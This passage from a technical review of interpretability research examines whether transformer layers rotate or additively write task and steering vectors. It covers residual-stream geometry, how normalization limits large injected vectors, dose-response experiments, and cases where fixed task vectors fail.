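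Henry compared these directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept forms. Henry's companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), defines these stretches using a curve of how well each layer separates the two groups of sentences. Each stretch runs from one low point of the curve to the next, with a peak in between.

Over 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between the first and last direction was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error can't easily explain this. When Henry estimated the same direction from two separate halves of the data, the cosine averaged 0.970 in seven models, although it was only 0.760 in Gemma 2 2B. Henry made this check at the layer with the best separation, but directions at the start of a stretch are probably noisier.

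The average also depends on how the method divides up the layers. A concept's direction can change more over a longer stretch of layers, and stretch length had a correlation of −0.53 with the cosine. Comparing one layer with the next avoids this problem, but estimates still differ between studies. In the original small GPT-2, Henry's average change per layer corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees, more than twice what Oskin found in models of the same design. How much a concept seems to turn therefore depends heavily on how researchers define its direction.

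Henry estimated every direction separately at each layer, so the figures compare different directions rather than tracking one vector. They are compatible with pure addition, because the cosine would also be 0.285 if a concept's first direction stayed unchanged while later blocks added perpendicular content 3.4 times as long.

In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) applied Procrustes analysis to six instruction-tuned models as they wrote code and translated text. The part of each step that no rotation could explain peaked at the last layer, which fits Oskin's account that the answer is written near the top. The size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth, which seems to conflict with earlier reports that rotation fades with depth, from Yang and colleagues for task vectors and from Fernando and Guitchounts for Jacobians.

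The constant size may not reflect anything the models learned. Oskin reports that Bhattacharya and Kolli caution that their own rotations may differ from the identity by about √(2d), where d is the number of dimensions. Two unrelated rotations differ by the same amount, and a fit with too few hidden states could produce such values. For Oskin's models, √(2d) is about 39, while a uniform turn of 29 degrees gives a difference of only 13.9.

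*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses "rotation" for yet another quantity. It measures the cosine similarity between two directions from the same layer, and defines rotation as the largest drop in that similarity from an early to a late layer. It tests the drop against 10,000 random relabelings of the data. A rotation that both directions share would not change the cosine between them, so this metric cannot detect Oskin's shared rotation, only movement of the two directions relative to each other.

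### Five layers that read and write

A smaller version of the previous section's 32-block example shows how adding new content can produce the rotation that Yang and colleagues found. Suppose each of five layers adds the first coordinate to the second, so (x, y) becomes (x, x + y). The vector (1, 0) ends up as (1, 5), with the original 1 still in the first coordinate.

Together, the five layers act as the matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (5, 1), which maps (1, 0) to (1, 5), a turn of about 79 degrees. The rotation factor Q in W's polar decomposition accounts for about 68 of those degrees, and the stretch accounts for the other 10 or 11. If the second coordinate is the answer direction, applying Q alone to (1, 0) raises its cosine with the answer from 0 to 0.93. Yang and colleagues saw the same kind of rise when they applied their fitted Q to early task vectors, but in this example the rise occurs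 even though no layer performs a rotation.

The example also reproduces the trend with depth, even though all its layers are identical. With n layers remaining, the tangent of the angle is n/2, so Q turns the vector by 68 degrees when five layers remain, 45 degrees when two remain and 27 degrees when one remains.

The angles also don't add up as they would for an actual rotation. Five turns of 27 degrees would total about 133 degrees, nearly twice the 68 degrees for the whole stack.

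Procrustes analysis would have the same problem. If hidden states in the example varied equally in all directions, the best rotation between the first and last layer would again be the 68-degree turn. Only about 3 percent of the squared length of (1, 5) would be perpendicular to the rotated vector, so most of what the layers wrote would look like rotated old content. Only the vector's growth to 5.1 times its original length would clearly indicate writing.

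The same doubt applies to Oskin's 29-degree turn. One layer of the example adds the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), whose antisymmetric part has 0.71 times the norm of the full matrix. This ratio is close to the 0.68 in Oskin's models and far from the 0.97 of an actual 29-degree rotation. The concept directions may therefore move together because layers keep reading from some directions and writing to others.

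The new content a layer writes can still be a linear function of what was there before. In the example, doubling the injected vector doubles everything the layers write. Additive writing is therefore compatible with near-linear transport, and conflicts only with the claim that layers rotate a vector and leave none of the original vector in place.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin used a model of the same design to estimate how much of a layer's update to the residual stream is linear. On new tokens, a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounted for 74 percent of the update in the median layer, and a rotation accounted for 63 percent. These percentages are ratios of lengths. As ratios of squared lengths, which ordinary linearity scores use, they are about 55 and 40 percent. They are also somewhat high because Oskin counted any component along the predicted direction, even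 when the map got its size wrong.

### Whole states and perturbations

Oskin's first paper tracks whole hidden states, while Yang and colleagues track the difference made by adding a task vector. If attention brings in the same content from other tokens with and without the task vector, that content cancels out of the difference. A layer could therefore rewrite most of a hidden state and still pass on the task vector almost unchanged.

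Oskin's measurements confirm that results for states do not carry over directly to perturbations. The matrix that best predicted a layer's update from the incoming states had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the update's average Jacobian, which describes how the update responds to small changes in those states. When Oskin used artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance, the cosine rose to 0.98. So in real models, a rotation fitted to hidden states does not reliably predict what happens to an injected vector.

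In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin added vectors before layer 3, each with a tenth of the typical norm of a hidden state. He then compared the resulting perturbation in later layers with the original vector and with the same vector after applying the rotations fitted to hidden states. Three layers later, the perturbation's cosine similarity was 0.70 with the original and 0.60 with the rotated version. The original was also the better match at all the other distances tested.

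However, the perturbation's cosine with the original fell from 0.89 after one layer to 0.25 after nine, as the model's response in other directions grew. None of Oskin's fitted maps predicted the direction of this response, although the comparison did not include Jacobians. In a 36-layer model, too, the original matched better than the rotated version from layer 7 to layer 31.

These responses showed no general drift toward answer words. Oskin measured how much of each perturbation lay within the 64 main directions of the unembedding. For random vectors and for directions the model uses heavily in its own processing, the amount was close to chance at every injection depth. It was clearly above chance only for vectors that already pointed along a token's row of the unembedding. So these models have no universal rotation that carries arbitrary content to the answer. Learned task vectors could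 still be exceptions, because gradient descent selects vectors whose effects favor the label words.

Oskin also showed one way a vector unlike any answer word can promote one. A feed-forward part has many units, each of which reads one direction and writes another. One unit at layer 10 writes in a direction that favors the word "around". Oskin added this unit's read direction to the stream at layer 8, which moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the model's predictions. With the unit's output removed, the same vector moved the word only from rank 981 to rank 869.

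Across the 12 units tested this way, about 86 percent of the effect passed through the chosen unit. This trained model uses the same mechanism as the five-layer example, except that the unit applies a nonlinear activation between reading and writing. Oskin chose directions to match individual units, so the experiment doesn't show that learned task vectors rely on so few components.

### How to tell turning from writing in a large model

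Oskin's experiments leave open what happens to a learned task vector in a model with billions of parameters. Researchers could find out without fitting a matrix. They would inject a task vector θ at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, record the perturbation Δ at every later layer, and compute

a = ⟨Δ, θ⟩ / ‖θ‖²,

where ⟨Δ, θ⟩ is the inner product. This number measures how much of the original vector remains. It stays at 1 if blocks only add perpendicular content, and falls to cos φ if they rotate θ by an angle φ without changing its length.

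Cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases because it divides by the length of Δ. The vector (1, 5) and a vector of length 1 turned by 79 degrees both have a cosine of 0.20 with (1, 0), but *a* is 1 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Oskin reported cosines for injected vectors, so the results don't show whether later layers erased the original or added much more on top of it. Both are plausible in large models, since Csordás and colleagues found blocks that erase as well as blocks that strengthen in Llama 3.1 70B.

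A value of 1 would not be conclusive, because layers could turn θ and lengthen it enough to keep the value at 1. Injecting a label direction u as well would help rule this out. Suppose that θ is perpendicular to u and that the layers rotate θ onto u. Rotations preserve right angles, so the same layers must move u to a direction perpendicular to u, even if they also lengthen every vector by the same factor. Layers that read θ and write u need not move u at all. In the five-layer example, they leave (0, 1) unchanged. Injecting u at layer 8 and measuring how much of it still points along u at the top would therefore show whether the layers act as a rotation on these two directions.

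A third intervention would test whether the model still uses the original vector. Researchers could subtract what is left of θ at a later layer, such as layer 20, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy did not drop, the layers in between would already have written everything the rest of the model needs.

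## Where the linear approximation fails: large vectors, other layers and other tasks

A Jacobian describes the effect of very small vectors, but a task vector has to be large enough to change the model's answer. Because of normalization, a vector's effect stops growing in proportion to its size once the vector is too large. Even below that limit, the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, and some tasks can't be performed by adding a fixed shift to the logits.

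### What normalization does to a large vector

Most current models normalize hidden states with RMSNorm. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes RMSNorm as dividing a hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. The division gives every hidden state the same length, though the constants can then change it.

Suppose a hidden state h has length r, and v is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to h. Adding a·v gives a state of length √(r² + a²). After normalization, the component along v makes up this fraction of the total length:

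a / √(r² + a²).

When a is small, this is about a/r, which is the linear prediction. The table gives the values for r = 10.

| a | Component along v | Linear prediction | Component along h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 | 0.10 |

The linear prediction is more than 10 percent too high once the added vector is longer than about 0.46 times the hidden state.

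The last column also shows that a large vector dominates the hidden state, so at a = 100 the next block receives nearly the same input whatever the prompt was. The linear approximation misses this effect because it predicts no change in the component along h. The actual loss is 0.5 percent at a = 1 and about 2 percent at a = 2, so it grows with the square of a. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth for the error of its first-order formulas and recommends keeping added vectors small.

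The skip connection bypasses normalization and carries the scaled vector a·v upward at full length. The blocks' outputs stay bounded because normalization gives their inputs a fixed length. A vector much longer than these outputs will therefore reach the top layer with its direction almost unchanged. A true rotation would turn the vector by the same angle at any length, so the rotation that Yang and colleagues describe can hold only up to a certain length.

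### Dose and response in eleven models

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens in the extreme case. As the strength α of an added vector v increases without limit, the logits approach

U·N(v),

where N is the final normalization and U the unembedding. The prompt no longer has any influence. This limit is simply the logit lens applied to the vector itself.

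The experiments covered eleven models: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of 12 concepts, such as joy, evil or medicine, the steering vector was the difference between the average hidden state for texts that expressed the concept and the average for texts that did not. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "clinical" and "patients" for medicine.

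When Taimeskhanov and colleagues injected vectors in early layers, the most likely tokens were less related to the concept. They expected this, since steering is known to work less well in those layers. Their limit suggests a more specific reason: a very strong vector can promote only the words it already decodes to, and vectors from early layers often decode to unrelated words, as Yang and colleagues' did.

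At moderate steering strengths, researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased, but some curves had a dip. For Gemma 3 1B steered toward evil, the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the irregularity.

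The softmax alone can produce the S-shape, so the curve is not evidence that the layers are nonlinear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived it from a simplified model with no layers above the injection and no normalization. The model's logits are exactly linear in α, and the curve bends only because the softmax converts them into probabilities. A task vector's accuracy would therefore level off with increasing strength even if the layers carried it perfectly linearly.

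The loss on ordinary text is better evidence. In the simplified model, it grows with α² near zero and later in proportion to α, without limit, because the logits of the favored words keep rising relative to those of the words that actually follow. In the real models, the loss on a million tokens of web text also rose quadratically at first, but then reached a plateau. Normalization can produce a plateau, but a softmax with linear logits can't. Strong vectors therefore clearly leave the linear range, though this doesn't show whether a typical task vector does.

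Yang and colleagues' substitute-vector test can't show it either, because it hardly varied the vectors' length. The noisy vectors used for the fit were all about 1.12 times as long as the trained vector θ, and the substitute was exactly as long as θ. If normalization halved the effect of every vector of that length, the fitted matrix's entries would be half as large and the matrix would work equally well.

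Another of their experiments did involve a longer vector. They trained one vector for translating English into French and one for turning masculine words into feminine ones, then injected the sum. With it, the model performed the combined task, such as turning "actor" into "actrice", much more accurately than with examples in the prompt. If the two vectors were equally long and nearly perpendicular, their sum was about 1.4 times as long as either. This suggests that the effects of two task vectors roughly add at this size, but accuracy is too coarse a measure to show that they add exactly.

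### The same vector counts for less in later layers

The effect of normalization depends on a vector's length relative to that of the hidden state, and hidden states get longer with depth. Vu and Nguyen, who worked with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, describe the growth as exponential.

Adding up independent block outputs of equal length would not cause such fast growth. As *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains, the sum of L independent vectors of length 1 has a typical length of √L, or about 5.7 for 32 blocks. But an output of length 1 from a late block would have little influence on such a long sum, so later blocks produce larger outputs, which lengthen the stream further. If every block added a perpendicular vector half as long as the current stream, the stream would grow by 12 percent per layer and become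 about 35 times as long after 32 layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that outputs aligned with the stream make it grow even faster.

This growth offers another explanation for why Todd and colleagues' function vectors lost most of their effect in late layers. They added the same vector at every depth, so its relative size fell as the hidden states grew. Growth in later layers can also shrink the share of a vector that was added earlier. A vector of length 5 added to a hidden state of length 10 makes up 0.45 of the normalized state. If the stream becomes 35 times as long and no block amplifies the vector, that fraction falls to 0.014. An early vector therefore depends on blocks that amplify it or respond by writing something larger. These proportions could be quite different in newer designs that limit hidden-state growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026)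 reviews several of these designs.

Within a single layer, lengths vary much less. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the length of the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B for 5,918 question-answer pairs and found a standard deviation of 2 to 13 percent of the average, depending on the layer. A vector of fixed length therefore has about the same relative size in every prompt, and normalization reduces its effect by a similar factor. This favors task-wide linearity as long as the vector's strength stays fixed.

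*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the vector's length to a fraction of the hidden state's length, from 0 to 1, so that strengths are comparable between layers. At a fraction of 1, a perpendicular vector is already well outside the linear range. Its normalized component is 0.71, while the linear approximation predicts 1.

A vector's size relative to the hidden state doesn't explain every difference between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering stopped working properly at layer 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters, where the typical hidden state had a length of about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes this to the injected vectors, which were scaled with the hidden state and so were 2.5 times larger. But if both grew by the same factor, the vectors' share of the normalized state did not change. The small number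 of remaining layers may be a better explanation.

### Do vectors at different depths work in the same way?

Yang and colleagues proposed one mechanism for all depths, in which later layers rotate early vectors toward the directions that late vectors already have. Sinii and colleagues concluded that steering relies on different learned mechanisms at different layers, because the perturbations from their early reasoning vectors became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perturbation from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the layer-15 vector, 0.23 with the layer-17 vector and 0.11 with the layer-20 vector.

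Perfectly linear layers could produce the same numbers, however. Let J be the matrix that carries a vector from a lower to a higher layer, and let g be the direction at the higher layer that improves the model's answers most. The best direction at the lower layer is then the pulled-back direction Jᵀg, and on reaching the higher layer it has become

JJᵀg.

If J is a rotation, JJᵀ is the identity matrix and the early vector arrives exactly as g. If J instead stretches one direction 20 times as much as another, the cosine between JJᵀg and g can fall to 0.1. If training found nearly the best vector for each layer, the low cosines are compatible with linear layers but not with layers that mostly rotate.

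Sinii and colleagues also tested task-wide linearity more directly, by taking the cosine between each token's perturbation and the average perturbation over all tokens. Under task-wide linearity, every cosine would be 1.

| Vector injected at layer 0 | One layer later | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

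If the perturbations are about equally long, a cosine of 0.57 means their common part makes up about a third of their squared length, and the other two thirds depend on the context. For vectors injected in the middle layers of the Qwen model, the final cosine was around 0.7, so about half of the squared length was common. No single matrix can reproduce the part that varies, because a matrix always maps the same vector to the same result. The layers could still be approximately linear in any one context.

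Sinii and colleagues' results may not apply to Yang and colleagues' classification vectors. Sinii and colleagues added their vector at every token, so each perturbation also includes what attention brings in from other steered tokens. Yang and colleagues added theirs only at the last token, which was the same in every SST-2 prompt, so its hidden states varied less. A vector can also succeed in more ways at mathematical reasoning than at a choice between two label words, so a single mechanism for classification and several for reasoning could both be correct.

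Some layers are also poor places to inject a vector. In the Qwen model, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 averaged only 21 percent accuracy, compared with 36 percent for layer 22 and 38 percent for layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalization at the input of layer 25. A vector trained to be added just after this step recovered most of the lost accuracy. The Llama model had no such gap, so the problem is specific to the Qwen model.

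### When the task merges with the query

Adding a vector is a natural way to set the task if the model stores the task as a separate direction. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) investigated when models do this by training small transformers on artificial tasks. In one experiment, each task was a biased die and the model had to predict the next roll. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the current one. The model had to infer from the sequence which of three dice or chains had produced it.

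If the task has its own direction, the hidden state is approximately an overall average plus a vector for the task and a vector for the current symbol. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the variation explained by task and symbol came from their interaction, which this sum leaves out.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
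| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

The tasks themselves can explain the difference. The next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, so the model can predict it from the task alone. With a Markov chain, the model has to combine the task with the current symbol to find the right probabilities, and these generally can't be written as the sum of a task part and a symbol part. By the last layers, the hidden state therefore represents the combined result. It still contains the task information, since task and symbol together leave only 0.5 percent of the last layer's variation unexplained, but no single direction represents the same chain for every symbol.

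Yan and colleagues could control the task directly in the middle layers, where the two parts of the hidden state were still separate. When they replaced the task part with a random mixture of the three task vectors, the predictions moved toward those for the same mixture of tasks. For the Markov chains, the gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

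Naming capitals resembles the Markov chains in that the answer depends on the combination of task and country. We therefore expect a fixed vector to work less well in the last layers, after the model has combined the two. This problem is less likely to show up on SST-2, which has two fixed answer words.

When Yan and colleagues included many rarer tasks in the training data, the models learned to handle tasks they had never seen, but used different directions for them than for familiar tasks. Removing the space spanned by the familiar task vectors from the middle layers of the Markov model made it perform worse on familiar tasks than it would with no benefit from context. On new tasks, the model lost only 13 percent of that benefit. Removing a different set of directions, chosen for their importance to the rarer tasks, eliminated nearly 100 percent of the benefit on new tasks and 2 percent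 on familiar ones. A matrix fitted to the vectors of familiar tasks would therefore contain little information about how the model carries a new one.

Large language models show signs of the same separation. Yan and colleagues gave 12 pretrained models familiar word tasks, such as antonyms, and variants with an unnatural change to the question or answer. In an example from Qwen2.5 7B, hidden states for the variants were nearly perpendicular to the plane of three familiar task vectors. This is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions would also be nearly perpendicular.

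Some tasks may have no compact task vector. Yan and colleagues hid strings of 20 balanced brackets among random symbols and trained a model to predict the sequences. The number of open brackets explained only 16 to 42 percent of the variation in hidden states, while the entire sequence of brackets so far explained about 97 percent. The model thus kept track of the whole history instead of a short summary. Task vectors persisted in Markov chains that depended on up to ten previous symbols, so a long memory alone does not cause this.

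*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) reports that task vectors for relational problems also become harder to tell apart as the problems get more complex. Its evidence comes from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which don't reliably preserve distances, so some of the overlap may be an artifact of the plots.

### Tasks that run in both directions

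*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that extracted vectors fail on a simple kind of task that combines a task with its inverse, such as capitalizing lowercase letters and lowercasing capitals. The table compares task vectors with ten-example prompts in Llama 7B.

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, backward | Vector, both | Examples, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase ↔ uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
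| Singular ↔ plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English ↔ French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Copying a letter | 0.83 | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

With the two-way letter task, the vectors usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

The paper explains the failure by treating an injected task vector as a single example. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one example gives the model a matrix of rank one, which maps every input to a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix can send x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. The paper relates these two cases to copying and antonyms, tasks on which the vectors did well.

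This explanation would also rule out capitalizing letters, since a rank-one matrix could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals. But the vectors did this with 91 percent accuracy, so the real model must be supplying much of the answer from its own processing of the query.

A better explanation is that under task-wide linearity, ignoring the final normalization, the vector shifts the logits by the same amounts for every query. Write L(A|a) for the logit of "A" after the query "a" without the vector, and let c be the advantage the vector gives "A" over "a". Switching the case correctly in both directions requires

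L(A|a) + c > L(a|a) and L(a|A) > L(A|A) + c.

Adding the two inequalities makes c disappear:

L(A|a) + L(a|A) > L(a|a) + L(A|A).

A vector can therefore work in both directions only if the model already favors switching the case over repeating the letter. The one-way task requires only the first inequality, which a large enough c always satisfies.

Injecting several vectors helped slightly. Llama 13B averaged 67.2 percent accuracy on two-way tasks when prompted with four examples. Replacing the hidden state of the last arrow with a task vector raised this to 70.4 percent, and doing so at every arrow raised it to 72.5 percent.

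These experiments used extracted vectors, and a learned vector might do better. But if the model tends to repeat the letter, a learned vector could solve the two-way task only by shifting the logits differently for lowercase and uppercase queries, which would violate task-wide linearity.
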